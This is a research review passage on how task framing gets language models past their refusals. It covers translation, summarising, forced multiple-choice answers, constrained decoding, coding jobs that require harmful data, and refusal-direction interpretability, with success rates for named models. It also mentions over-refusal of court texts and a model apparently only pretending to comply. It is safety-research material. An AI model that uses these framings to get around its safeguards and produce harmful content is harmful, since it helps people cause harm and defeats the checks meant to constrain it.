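Failure-First tested the differences with Cochran's Q, which checks whether success rates differ between conditions when the same items go through all of them. The test uses only the items whose outcome changes between conditions. Q was 95.9, compared with about 4 expected by chance. Each of the four models showed the effect. Even Nemotron, the weakest case, went from 20% on direct requests to 100% on format requests. The four indirect framings can't be ranked because their intervals overlap.

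The sample sizes in Failure-First do not add up. Twelve sets of material, five framings and four models should give 240 responses, but the paper reports 200, with 40 per framing and ten per framing for each model. The percentages and the value of Q also fit 200, so 40 responses are missing without explanation. They could not have reversed the result. Even if all eight missing direct requests had succeeded and all eight missing transcriptions had failed, the success rates would be 35% for direct requests and 75% for transcriptions.

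Ten responses are very few for judging a single model. The project's annual report, *The State of Adversarial AI Safety 2026* (Wedd, 2026), sets a minimum of 20 for any claim. The pooled figures are more reliable, but their 40 responses are not fully independent because the four models answered the same few requests, so the intervals in the table should be wider. The report also lists a category of attacks called "task framing" that succeeded fully or partly in only 10% of 20 tries. Those attacks may have worked quite differently, but the figure is a reason not to generalise from a single set of prompts.

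One model, Gemma 3 27B, graded every response, including its own. Self-grading can't account for the main result, because the format requests also succeeded every time on the other three models. The larger worry is that a grader can make different mistakes under different framings, and so create or exaggerate a difference between them. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) compared graders on 45 responses to requests that had been moved to another time, all of which had compliant reference labels. An 8B grader labelled three of them as compliant, an older 9B Gemma model labelled none, and a 20B model from OpenAI labelled all 45. That study did not test Gemma 3 27B, and Failure-First itself calls for a second grader before anyone treats its figures as definitive.

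Failure-First says its three hypotheses were pre-registered, meaning that it published them before the experiment. But the third was about models' written reasoning in its earlier report, and by the experiment it had become about whether framing matters more than the particular harmful content. The project also advertises commercial services at the end of the report, which gives it some interest in alarming results, though it did disclose the self-grading and the small samples.

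Failure-First also reports two results that seem to conflict. "Gemma 27B" refused every request in a test of format requests on eight open models, but Gemma 3 27B complied with every request in the matched comparison. These are probably the same model, because Gemma 3 27B is the only one of that size in Failure-First's review of the Gemma family. However, the test report doesn't include a version number, and Google had also released a 27B model in the previous generation.

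If it is the same model, the zero figure is doubtful. Failure-First obtained it by keyword matching, which it considers unreliable for such requests. For example, keyword matching put the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 4.3%, while a model grader put it at 30.4%. Failure-First's *Scaling the Evaluation* also mentions 28 prompts that all succeeded against Gemma 3 27B, again judged by keyword matching. The project had selected those prompts for their success, but they do show that the model is not generally resistant. The two format tests also used different prompts, so the discrepancy doesn't refute the matched comparison, though it does make the 100% look less like a fixed property of the model.

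### Restating harm and adding to it

The most serious problem with Failure-First's comparison, which even a perfect grader would not fix, is that its prompts differ in how much harmful material the model has to supply. To comply with a direct request, a model has to supply the material from its own knowledge. The translation and transcription prompts had harmful content embedded in them, and the summarising prompt contained a harmful document, so a model could comply with these by giving the user's text back in another form. The format prompt asked the model to populate a template "with harmful field values", but Failure-First withheld the prompts, so it is unclear how many of those values the model had to invent.

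The experiment therefore changed two things at once, the task and the amount of harm the model had to add. A model that sensibly refused to write a dangerous text but agreed to summarise one would produce much the same table. The project's grading method makes the two effects harder to separate. According to Failure-First, the grader reads a response, infers what instruction the model was following, and then judges whether the response is harmful compliance. A faithful translation of a harmful text is still a harmful text, so a grader that has to infer the instruction from the response could easily treat the translation as newly written.

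The missing quantity is what the response adds for somebody who already has the source. If *s* is the supplied text, *y* the response, and *H* some measure of how much a collection of text would help a person do harm, it can be written as

$$A(y \mid s) = H(s, y) - H(s)$$

A direct request contains almost no harmful material, so nearly all the harm in the response counts as added. The added harm *A* is close to zero for a faithful summary, and for a translation it depends on whether the reader could already read the source *s*. An attack success rate measures either whether the model refused or whether the response *y* looks harmful on its own, rather than *A*.

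Chu and colleagues came closest to measuring this. They used a model with few safeguards to write 1,357 harmful texts, averaging about 311 tokens, and asked nine models to perform nine ordinary tasks with each text. OpenAI's moderation classifier decided whether each response was harmful. Another model scored the harmful responses from 1 to 5 for groundedness, which is how much a response draws on the supplied text. Harmful translations, summaries and polished texts averaged above 4.9, so almost everything in them came from the user. When the task was to write posts on the text's general topic, which requires more of the model's own knowledge, only 7.1% of responses were harmful, and those averaged 3.2 for groundedness.

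Groundedness is still an imperfect substitute for *A*. A response could repeat nine paragraphs faithfully, correct a dangerous mistake in the tenth, and score close to 5. That score would hide the kind of addition that OpenAI's policy on transformations was meant to prevent.

In a smaller experiment, Chu and colleagues kept the task the same and changed where the material could come from. They asked models to write posts about a fictional character, either from a supplied hateful text alone or from that text and the model's own knowledge. GPT-4 Turbo produced harmful posts 32 percentage points more often when restricted to the supplied text, and Vicuna 23 points more often. Llama 2 and Llama 3 produced none in either case. Chu and colleagues infer that supplied material gets less scrutiny than material the models generate themselves. But a post that mixes in other material may contain less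 of the hateful text, which could also explain the lower rate.

They think restating harmful material can be wrong. They cite a professional code that requires translators to refuse material such as weapon-making instructions, and the case of a man convicted of supporting al-Qaeda, partly for translating its propaganda. This argument is stronger against some translations than against a short summary for the person who supplied the text.

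A model can comply with a format request without saying anything harmful. In tests on models with fewer than three billion parameters, Failure-First found that 96% to 100% of responses had the requested structure, but its model grader judged only 43% to 63% harmful. The others included forms filled with vague text or placeholders. A judge that counted every completed form as a successful attack would therefore have considerably overstated the harm.

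A similar test with a planted secret would not need to distinguish text the model copied from text it invented, because the attacker only wants a copy of the secret.

### Why translation looks safest in one study and weak in another

Llama 2 refused translation more than any other task in Fu and colleagues' main test, while the models in Failure-First's comparison translated nearly everything. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Fu and colleagues compared translation with other tasks on supplied text, while Failure-First compared it mainly with a direct request. Translation and summarising each succeeded 38 times out of 40 in Failure-First's test, which is too close to the maximum for much difference between them to show.

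| Study and model | What the figures count | Summarising | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, Llama 2-7B | No refusal phrase | 26.0% | 7.7% |
| Fu and colleagues, Gemini Pro, one long chat | No refusal phrase | 28% | 4% |
| Fu and colleagues, Gemini Pro, new chat each time | No refusal phrase | 42% | 39% |
| Failure-First, four models | Full or partial harmful compliance | 95.0% | 95.0% |
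| Chu and colleagues, average of nine models | Harmful response | 40.0% | 51.2% |

The order is reversed in Chu and colleagues' study, where translation is the riskiest of the nine tasks. This is probably partly because of what they counted. A translation keeps every harmful sentence, while a summary can describe a hateful text in terms mild enough to pass a moderation classifier. A model that agreed to both requests equally often could therefore score worse on translation, although Fu and colleagues' phrase search would have shown no difference.

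Models can also refuse to summarise a text more often than they refuse to translate it. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, took 100 passages from Swiss criminal rulings, most of them about sexual offences, and asked five open-weight models to translate and summarise them in four languages. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B refused 14.7% of the summaries and 7.0% of the translations. Llama 3.3 70B refused 7.2% and 6.4%, and the other three models refused almost nothing. These were over-refusals, because the passages describe crimes for a court and don't explain how to commit them.

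Wuhrmann and colleagues also found that the refusal rate for translation can depend on the target language. Llama 3.3 refused 13.6% of translations into French but 1.9% of translations of the same passages into German. The target language made far more difference than the choice between translating and summarising. Fu and colleagues tested only translation from English into Chinese, so even their result for Llama 2 might have been different with another pair of languages.

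Llama 2's reluctance to translate was therefore probably peculiar to that model, and perhaps to that language pair. Uneven safety training could have caused it. Chu and colleagues read 500 examples from a large public preference dataset and found none that resembled translation, although Llama 2's training data may have been different.

### Newer models

Failure-First recommended repeating its matched comparison on the leading companies' models, but the closest it came was a separate test of 25 format requests, graded by a model. After it removed responses the grader could not process, GPT-5.2 had complied with 8 of 19 requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 7 of 23 and Gemini 3 Flash with 5 of 21. The same models complied with 2% to 9% of requests in an earlier test, but those requests were different, so the increase is only suggestive. These results conflict with another Failure-First page, which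 reports that every leading model the project tried complied with every format request in a set designed for the purpose.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (October 2026) provides more recent evidence that structure matters. Attacks that put a request inside a structured wrapper or schema were one of the two most successful categories on average across the systems tested, along with role-play and templates. Across all attacks, the rate of unsafe responses rose from 1.6% to at least 14.8% for violent crime but fell from 20.3% to 17.7% for sexual content, so disguising a request can also make it less effective. The benchmark omits results for deceptive framings because of a fault in the automatic evaluation.

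Chu and colleagues tested two proprietary models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Averaged over the nine tasks, GPT-5.2 gave harmful responses 35.5% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 38.9%. Gemini's rate for translation alone was 61.4%. GPT-4 Turbo, a much older model, averaged 21.7%. Chu and colleagues conclude that newer models are not necessarily safer in this respect.

OpenAI may have intended some of the increase from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2, because it published its exemption for transformation tasks between the two releases. Chu and colleagues didn't ask the models directly for the same harmful material, so their results can't show how much of it GPT-5.2 would have produced if the user hadn't supplied the text.

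## Experiments in which finishing the task requires the harmful output

Some tasks can't be finished unless the model writes something harmful itself. The model then can't be excused on the grounds that it added nothing to what the user pasted in, as it could be if it only summarised a harmful text. Researchers have tested models on several such tasks, which differ mainly in how hard they push the model towards an answer.

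### Multiple-choice questions with no harmless answer

Multiple-choice questions put fairly mild pressure on a model, because it can always ignore the options and decline. For *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), annotators wrote 300 multiple-choice questions about how to do something harmful, each with four harmful answers. The questions covered public disorder, deception, violence, fraud and invasion of privacy in equal numbers, and each had a Chinese and an English version.

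Chen and colleagues put every question to 14 models in seven ways. The mildest version was the open question alone. Later versions added the options, then a request for a choice, then a request for reasons. The last two also included a request for a concrete procedure, and in the final one the researchers invited the model to suggest a better method. The table gives attack success rates in English for six of the models. Its last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers added a fifth option that let the model refuse.

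| Model | Open question | Choice with reasons | The same, with an option to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.7% | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.7% | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.3% | 70.0% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.3% | 96.7% | 6.7% |

These rates count a response as a success even if the model only states a preference for one of the harmful options, which adds little new information. In Chinese, GPT-4o scored almost as high when it had to choose without explaining (30.0%) as when it had to explain (31.0%). Chen and colleagues therefore also used a stricter measure, meant to count only responses with usable steps or information that makes the harm much easier to carry out. By that measure, the average across models still rose from 5.0% for open questions to 51.7% for a choice with reasons in English,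 and from 4.7% to 53.4% in Chinese.

The stricter measure may be looser than its definition, because the instructions also let the automated judge count a logical reason in favour of a harmful option. But human annotators who applied the strict definition to 300 responses agreed with the judge on 92.7% of them, so the loose wording probably made only a modest difference.

The models mostly explained and extended harmful ideas that the user supplied, and seldom came up with their own. When Chen and colleagues kept the harmful questions but replaced the options with harmless ones, the stricter success rate, which had ranged from 26.7% to 71.0% across the four models tested, fell to 2.0% or less in all of them. When they removed the options, GPT-4o's ordinary success rate in Chinese fell from 31.0% to 8.7%. The study therefore only partly answers the objection that models restate what they are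 given.

The models were also more careful when the questions were more demanding. By the stricter measure, the average fell from 53.4% for a choice with reasons to 31.6% for the most demanding version in Chinese, and from 51.7% to 44.1% in English. If pressure to answer were the whole explanation, the extra demands should not have lowered the average. A request for a concrete procedure may look more like the direct requests that models have learned to refuse, which would fit Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation.

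#### Room to refuse, and time to think

If competing objectives cause the failure, giving the model a valid way to decline should restore refusals. It did so for five of the six models (last column of the table). The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, picked the refusal option in only 2.0% of cases, although it refused in its own words in another 33.3%.

However, an option to refuse also reminds the model that refusing is possible. When Chen and colleagues instead added a general reminder about safety and ethics to GPT-4o's system prompt, the attack's success rate fell to the same 1.3%. At least for GPT-4o, the result with the option therefore can't show whether the option itself mattered or only the reminder.

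Step-by-step reasoning before the answer gave little protection. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, with its reasoning switched on and off. When the prompt asked for a choice with reasons, turning reasoning on lowered the attack's success rate from 96.0% to 86.7% in Chinese but barely changed it in English (97.7% to 98.3%). On English questions that were labelled as multiple-choice but did not ask for a choice, the rate rose from 63.7% to 95.0% with reasoning. Results from one small model are weak evidence of how larger reasoning models behave.

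#### Questions written by other models

The low success rates against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 rose sharply when models wrote the questions. On 300 Chinese questions written by GPT-5, requests for a choice with reasons succeeded 99.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and 82.7% against GPT-5, compared with 5.7% and 1.7% on the human-written Chinese questions. Both models gave harmful help on only 5.3% of the open form of the GPT-5-written questions.

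These figures are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues used only the looser measure for them, and note that the generated questions may be subtler or closer to the boundary of what is harmful. Some of the material in the study is also fairly mild. In one sanitised example of a successful attack on GPT-5, the question is how one party can avoid providing incentives it owes another. A model might reasonably treat that differently from a question about violence.

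### Software that rules out a refusal

A model can ignore a request for a table or a JSON form and apologise instead. Constrained decoding prevents this by using software to restrict which tokens the model can write next. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the dominant way of enforcing a structure on a model's output. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer it to developers.

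At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software works out which tokens the required structure allows at that point and sets the probability of all the others to zero. If *m* is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other, the new probability of token *v* is

$$P'(y_t = v) = \frac{m_t(v)\,P(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\sum_{u} m_t(u)\,P(u \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

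where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a model gives 98% of the probability to a word that opens an apology and 1% to an opening bracket. If the structure allows only the bracket, the bracket's probability becomes 100%. The model's strong tendency to refuse has had no effect on the output at all.

After that, the model can still write a refusal if one of the fields accepts free text, although it has already passed the opening words of its response, where Qi and colleagues found that safety training had most of its effect. If every field accepts only a number or one of a few fixed values, the model has nowhere to write a refusal.

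Developers have good reason to use such a blunt method, because a program that reads the output may break if a single bracket is missing, and training alone doesn't prevent every mistake. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a version of GPT-4o trained on complicated structures scored 93% on the company's own benchmark, and that constrained decoding raised this to 100%.

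OpenAI also lets its model refuse an unsafe request when the developer has specified a structure. The response then carries the refusal in a separate field that the developer's program can detect. OpenAI's current documentation, *Structured Outputs*, still lists this as a benefit of the feature. Constrained decoding therefore doesn't have to force a model to comply, as long as the company that runs the model gives it a way to refuse and the model uses it. Even so, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found in *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2026) that an attack through constrained decoding succeeded 94.3% to 99.5% of the time on leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

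For confidentiality, it matters who sets the structure. A customer using the garden furniture shop's chat window can ask for an answer formatted as a table, but the shop's software decides whether to constrain the output. The customer could use constrained decoding against the shop only if the shop let customers specify the structure. But if the shop required every answer to fit a rigid form, it could accidentally leave its assistant with no way to say that a price is private. OpenAI describes its exit from the required structure as a way to refuse unsafe requests and doesn't mention requests for secrets.

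Structured notation may also weaken refusals when it appears only in the input. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a search engine or an email account, and its input normally includes a structured list of those tools. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the same harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B set up as a chatbot and as an agent. The model refused 58% of the requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent.

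That comparison also changed the model's instructions and the role described to it, but the researchers' measurements inside the model suggest that the tool list's notation was the main cause. The researchers suggest that the model treats this notation as a cue to act because training so often paired it with taking action. If so, a format can make a model more compliant even when it allows a refusal and doesn't demand an answer.

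### Harmful data for a programming job

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents*, studied programming jobs that a model can't complete without writing harmful data. They call it Internal Safety Collapse when a model refuses a direct request for harmful material but produces the same material after inferring that a job requires it. In the main tests, the user supplied a harmful question but no answer, so the model had to answer from its own knowledge. This design addresses the objection about restated text much better than the multiple-choice study does.

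The main tests used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, three programming jobs and four models from late 2025. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a failure of content safety. When the models received the whole job in one message, they failed 92% of the time on average, compared with 51% for the strongest of 14 other jailbreak methods on the same requests. A second automated judge, Qwen3Guard, rated about 94% of the responses to the programming jobs as harmful, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-4o's standards alone.

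| Model | Best of the 14 other methods on this model | Programming job, one message | Programming job, as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.3% | 87.7% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.3% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.0% | 94.0% | 77.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | 64.0% | 96.7% | 74.3% |

The contrast was greatest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resisted the other methods far better than the other models did but failed about as often as GPT-5.2 on the programming jobs. Developers may have trained their models against the 14 other methods, which were already public, and this could explain some of the gap.

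#### Chat and agent

In the agent tests, the models could read files, run the program and revise their work any number of times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed slightly more often as an agent than in a single chat reply, while Grok 4.1 failed much less often. Grok went from worst of the four models in chat to best as an agent, and Claude went from joint best to worst.

Wu and colleagues offer an explanation based on another model's written reasoning. The harmful requirement in a single message is visible from the start and can prompt a refusal, whereas an agent discovers it gradually and may continue even after noticing the harm. This would fit Claude's result, though an increase of four percentage points is small enough to be chance. By the same explanation, failure rates should have risen for Grok and Gemini, but they fell by 22 and 17 points.

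A lower failure rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model refused more. Gemini 3 Pro's other responses were mostly explanations of how to finish the job, without the data. Wu and colleagues suspect that it recognised the problem and only pretended to comply. A model may also write less harmful data because it lacks the skill to do the job. On one job, the 14-billion-parameter versions of three generations of Alibaba's Qwen model wrote harmful data 11%, 22% and 80% of the time, from oldest to newest. The older ones mostly misunderstood the job or filled in something harmless. Better programming ability can evidently make this weakness worse.

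#### Newer models and the limits of the results

Wu and colleagues say that even Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, can fail this way. Their public collection records cases for 62 models, including Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. But they give no failure rate for Fable 5, and a recorded case shows only that some version of a task got the model to produce the harmful output at least once. The collection could therefore include both a model that failed once in a hundred attempts and one that failed nearly every time.

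The tasks were also far from a random sample of programming work. The full benchmark contains 53 tasks from eight disciplines, and Wu and colleagues kept a task only if at least one of five test models produced the harmful material within five attempts but refused to produce it when asked directly. None of those five models was among the four in the main comparison, so the selection alone does not explain the high rates there, but it still favoured tasks that tend to elicit harmful output.

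Wu and colleagues say that their results do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use. They measured the severity of harm for only three of the 53 tasks, because judging the others would require experts in fields such as chemistry. They accept that the boundary between a failure and acceptable work with dangerous material depends on context.

### A legitimate reason or pressure to finish

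Two things could plausibly explain why the programming jobs work so well. Wu and colleagues favour task pressure, a tendency to finish the task that models may acquire when developers reward them for completed work, such as code that passes its tests. The other explanation is that the job provides a legitimate reason for the harmful output. People who build content filters need harmful examples to test them on, so a model may treat writing a few as acceptable. Under task pressure, a model should supply harmful data for any job that requires it, whereas if the reason matters, it should do so mainly for jobs that normally use such data.

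Wu and colleagues compared a genuine job that requires harmful examples with an invented one and with an unrelated one that doesn't require them. GPT-5.2 failed 97% of the time on the genuine job, 43% on the invented one and 23% on the unrelated one. All three demanded completion, so pressure to finish alone can't explain the difference. DeepSeek V3.2 failed 98%, 94% and 73% of the time, which suggests that a much weaker reason was enough to make it fail. The invented job differed between the models, so 43% and 94% are not directly comparable.

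In another test, Wu and colleagues took 100 cases in which the task had produced harmful data and asked the model for the same data directly. They gave the same stated purpose but left out the unfinished program and its error messages, which removed most of the pressure to comply. The model refused 74 times. They ran most of their additional tests on GPT-5.2, possibly including this one.

| | Unfinished program | Direct request |
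|---|---|---|
| Harmful data suit the job | 97% failures | At most 26% |
| Harmful data have no place in the job | 23% failures | Not reported |

On these figures, GPT-5.2 usually didn't comply when given only a reason or only an unfinished job, but it almost always complied when given both. The figures come from separate tests, and the 26% is only an upper limit, because a response that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. Even so, the difference is large enough that it seems unlikely that either factor alone explains the compliance.

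The multiple-choice results support this. The questions gave no legitimate reason to answer, only a format that called for a choice. DeepSeek V3.2, which needed little justification to comply in Wu and colleagues' test, complied with 96.7% of the English questions. GPT-5, a predecessor of GPT-5.2, complied with 4.3%. Pressure to answer seems to be enough to make some models comply, while others also need the harmful output to make sense as part of the task.

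Another way to test the role of pressure to finish the task is to give the model permission to fail. In *SafeRedirect*, Pan, Wu and Yao (2026) gave seven recent models programming jobs from an earlier version of Wu and colleagues' benchmark. The models produced unsafe output 71.2% of the time on average. An ordinary safety reminder reduced this to 55.0%. An instruction that explicitly allowed the model to leave the job unfinished reduced it to 8.0%, and to zero for GPT-5.2. If the models had produced unsafe output only because the job gave them a legitimate reason to, permission to fail should have made little difference.

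The instruction relieved the pressure, but it also forbade the harmful content and named the kinds of job in which a model might otherwise treat that content as acceptable, so it removed the legitimate reason as well. Pan, Wu and Yao tested reduced versions on three models and found that both the permission to fail and the specific description of the jobs were essential in every one. This again suggests that both causes contribute.

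Letting the model reason for longer did not help much here either. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, its failure rate fell only from 97% to 89%. A model that treats the task as legitimate may use the extra reasoning to do it better.

The two explanations suggest different disclosure attacks. If pressure to finish can make a model reveal a secret, the shop's assistant should disclose its supplier's price more often when a form requires it than when the field is optional. If a legitimate reason matters more, a customer should have more success by claiming to be the shop's accountant. Pressure to finish may be less dangerous to secrets than to content safety, because a model can finish the task by making something up. An invented price completes the form without leaking anything, but harmful instructions written to complete a task may be as harmful as any others.

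## Evidence from inside models and from their written reasoning

A model that writes harmful text to complete a task may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and written the text anyway. The output looks the same either way, but a model that missed the harm has to learn to detect it in a new kind of task, while one that detected it has to learn to act on that. To tell which happened, researchers have examined the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt and the reasoning that some models write before they answer.

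### The refusal direction

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. To find out what refusing looks like in these numbers, researchers collect a set *R* of prompts that the model refuses and a set *A* that it answers. They average the activations *h* of each set at one layer and subtract:

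$$r = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x)$$

The result, *r*, is the refusal direction. Researchers can remove it from a model's activations while the model is running. If $\hat{r}$ is *r* scaled to length 1, they replace *h* with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

Suppose a model had only two activations, averaging (4, 4) on refused prompts and (1, 0) on answered ones. The refusal direction would be the difference, (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat{r}$ is (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt with activations (5, 5) has a component of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 along that direction. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) from (5, 5) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along the refusal direction, and the rest of the activations is unchanged.

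In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that removing a single direction from chat models' activations at every layer and token largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This is good evidence that the direction helps to cause refusals, but it is less clear what the direction represents. Such experiments calculate it by subtracting the average activations for answered prompts from those for refused prompts. The refused prompts are usually harmful and the answered ones harmless, so the result mixes harmfulness with refusal.

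### Does each task have its own threshold?

Maskey and colleagues used this method to compare tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a simple classifier at each layer to identify from the activations whether the task was translation, sentiment analysis, rephrasing, decryption or answering questions from a supplied text. It was right 80% of the time at the first layer and 99% by the sixth. Yet the model's refusals of harmful requests depended on much the same refusal direction whatever the task. Removing that one direction cut the refusal rate from 68% to 20%.

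Maskey and colleagues count refusing to translate a harmful sentence as an over-refusal. Over-refusals varied more from task to task. Removing the general refusal direction cut them from 55% to 25%, but it also reduced refusals of harmful requests to 20%. A correction fitted to each task eliminated over-refusals and reduced refusals of harmful requests only to 30%.

These results only partly support the idea that each task has its own safety threshold. Under this idea, a model refuses when the strength of a single refusal signal, $h \cdot \hat{r}$, exceeds a cut-off that is lower for some tasks than for others. The shared direction for harmful requests fits this well. But if only the cut-off varied, over-refusals should also lie along that direction, and in Llama they do so only partly. Across a wider set of tasks, the best single direction captured 79.7% of the variation in Llama's harmful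 refusals and 46.9% of the variation in its over-refusals.

The mismatch may be specific to Llama. The corresponding figures were 78.9% and 74.6% in Qwen2.5-7B and 73.5% and 67.3% in Gemma 3 4B, so a threshold may describe those two models fairly well, though all three models are small.

The classifier's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the task to decide whether to refuse. Every translation request used the same opening words, so the classifier could identify the task at the first layer from the word "translate". All 48 over-refusals in the first comparison came from just two tasks, translation and sentiment analysis. The wider test gives better evidence that the task affects behaviour. Llama needlessly refused 17 of 186 requests to reply to a text in conversation, but only one of 186 requests to shuffle a text's words.

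### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate harmfulness from refusal, which the refusal direction mixes. A chat prompt normally ends with a few formatting markers after the user's last word. Activations at the user's last word grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it, while activations at the last marker grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles.

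Zhao and colleagues checked that the directions had different effects by asking models whether a request could cause harm, with "certainly" meaning yes. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "no" to "certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "no". A reader of their post on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "no" is not the same as declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may be fairly shallow, producing whichever words express refusal in a given context. That would fit Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer.

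Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong, so the models did not refuse requests that they still represented as harmful.

Other jailbreaks do interfere with recognition. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B under three kinds of successful attack.

| Attack | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt |
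|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | Active | Suppressed |
| Rewording the request | Suppressed | Active |
| Hiding the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The second row is hard for any simple account to explain, because the model complied even though its refusal signal was active. In the third row, which is the closest to a change of task, the model seems not to have detected the harm when it processed the prompt.

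The harmfulness signal came back in all three cases once the model started writing, though more weakly for the code attack. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model knows what it is producing. That may be too strong, because they found this later signal by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so it could just reflect the harmful text already written. They also trained the models to activate both signals together, which cut the average attack success rate more than fourfold. The training also included ordinary examples of refusals, so linking the signals may explain only part of the drop.

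### A required format

The code attack changed both the task and the wording of the request. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing only the format in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*. They took questions from a public test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, and gave each one to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even for questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form.

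For those questions, the cosine similarity between Llama's activations and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in the open version and under 0.04 in the multiple-choice version. For harmless questions, it was about 0.03. Epifantsev and colleagues took these measurements before the model had written anything. The refusal signal was already weaker by the end of the prompt, so the format did more than take the place of an apology in the response.

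The instruction to reply with only a letter was the main reason Llama became less likely to start a refusal. Adding it cut the probability that Llama would begin with the word it usually opens refusals with from about 50% to about 5%. Telling the model that the question was multiple-choice with one correct option, without restricting its reply, left that probability between 34% and 52%. This supports Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives, because the effect came mainly from the demand for a particular output.

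Epifantsev and colleagues tested that competition more directly by disabling the ten components that contributed most to choosing a letter, but the effect was weak. In Llama, the probability of the refusal word rose from under 1% to about 5%, and in Qwen refusals did not return. They measured the refusal direction but did not measure harmfulness separately, so the experiment does not show whether Llama stopped recognising the hazard.

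### Able to recognise harm, but not doing so

A model may also be able to recognise a harmful request but fail to do so in normal use. Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, gave ten open models harmful requests in their usual script and in rewritten forms, such as Arabic in Latin letters. Qwen3-4B refused 94% of the requests in Arabic script and 5% in Latin letters. Yet when asked to pick the meaning of a rewritten request from four similar options, it was right 78.5% of the time.

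Although the models refused rewritten requests less often, only 1.0% of 12,000 responses across all models and scripts contained specific harmful content. The models mostly answered rewritten requests with text on some other subject. When Bin Safi had models decode the request before responding to their own decoding, refusals increased in 11 of 15 combinations of model and script. A request to summarise a plainly written document is not hard to read, so difficulty reading the request probably explains lost refusals better for disguised text than for ordinary changes of task.

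Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, looked for the same distinction in content guards, which are separate models that check prompts for harmful material. They trained a classifier to detect harm in a guard's activations on plain text, then applied it to the same kind of text disguised in 19 ways. They counted a failure of enforcement if the classifier detected harm but the guard still passed the prompt, and a failure of representation if the guard had never represented the harm.

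The study tested two open guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful prompts in each disguise. Only one disguise produced enforcement failures that survived the strictest check, on 8 of the 100 prompts for one guard and 7 for the other. For genuine ciphers, the study could not determine whether the guards had represented the harm at all. It did not test chat models asked for a summary, so it provides no direct evidence about them.

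The controls in Zhang and colleagues' study may be more useful than its results. A conventional significance test suggested that the classifier could detect harm in 17 of the 19 disguises for one guard and 12 for the other. These counts fell to six and seven after the researchers allowed for differences in length between harmful and harmless prompts. A classifier can evidently appear to detect a concept inside a model when it has detected something simpler, such as prompt length. Maskey and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with one of their own classifiers, which could already separate harmful refusals from over-refusals almost perfectly at the first layer, probably because the two sets of prompts came from different sources.

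### What models write before they answer

A model's written reasoning, or reasoning trace, seems to offer easier evidence, and the traces include two kinds of failure. In one trace from the programming jobs that Wu and colleagues studied, MiMo-7B-RL, a small reasoning model, described a request as harmful and then planned to write the harmful text because the job needed it. In a test that gave models more room to reason, the traces were mostly about how to finish the job and contained little about whether the content was appropriate.

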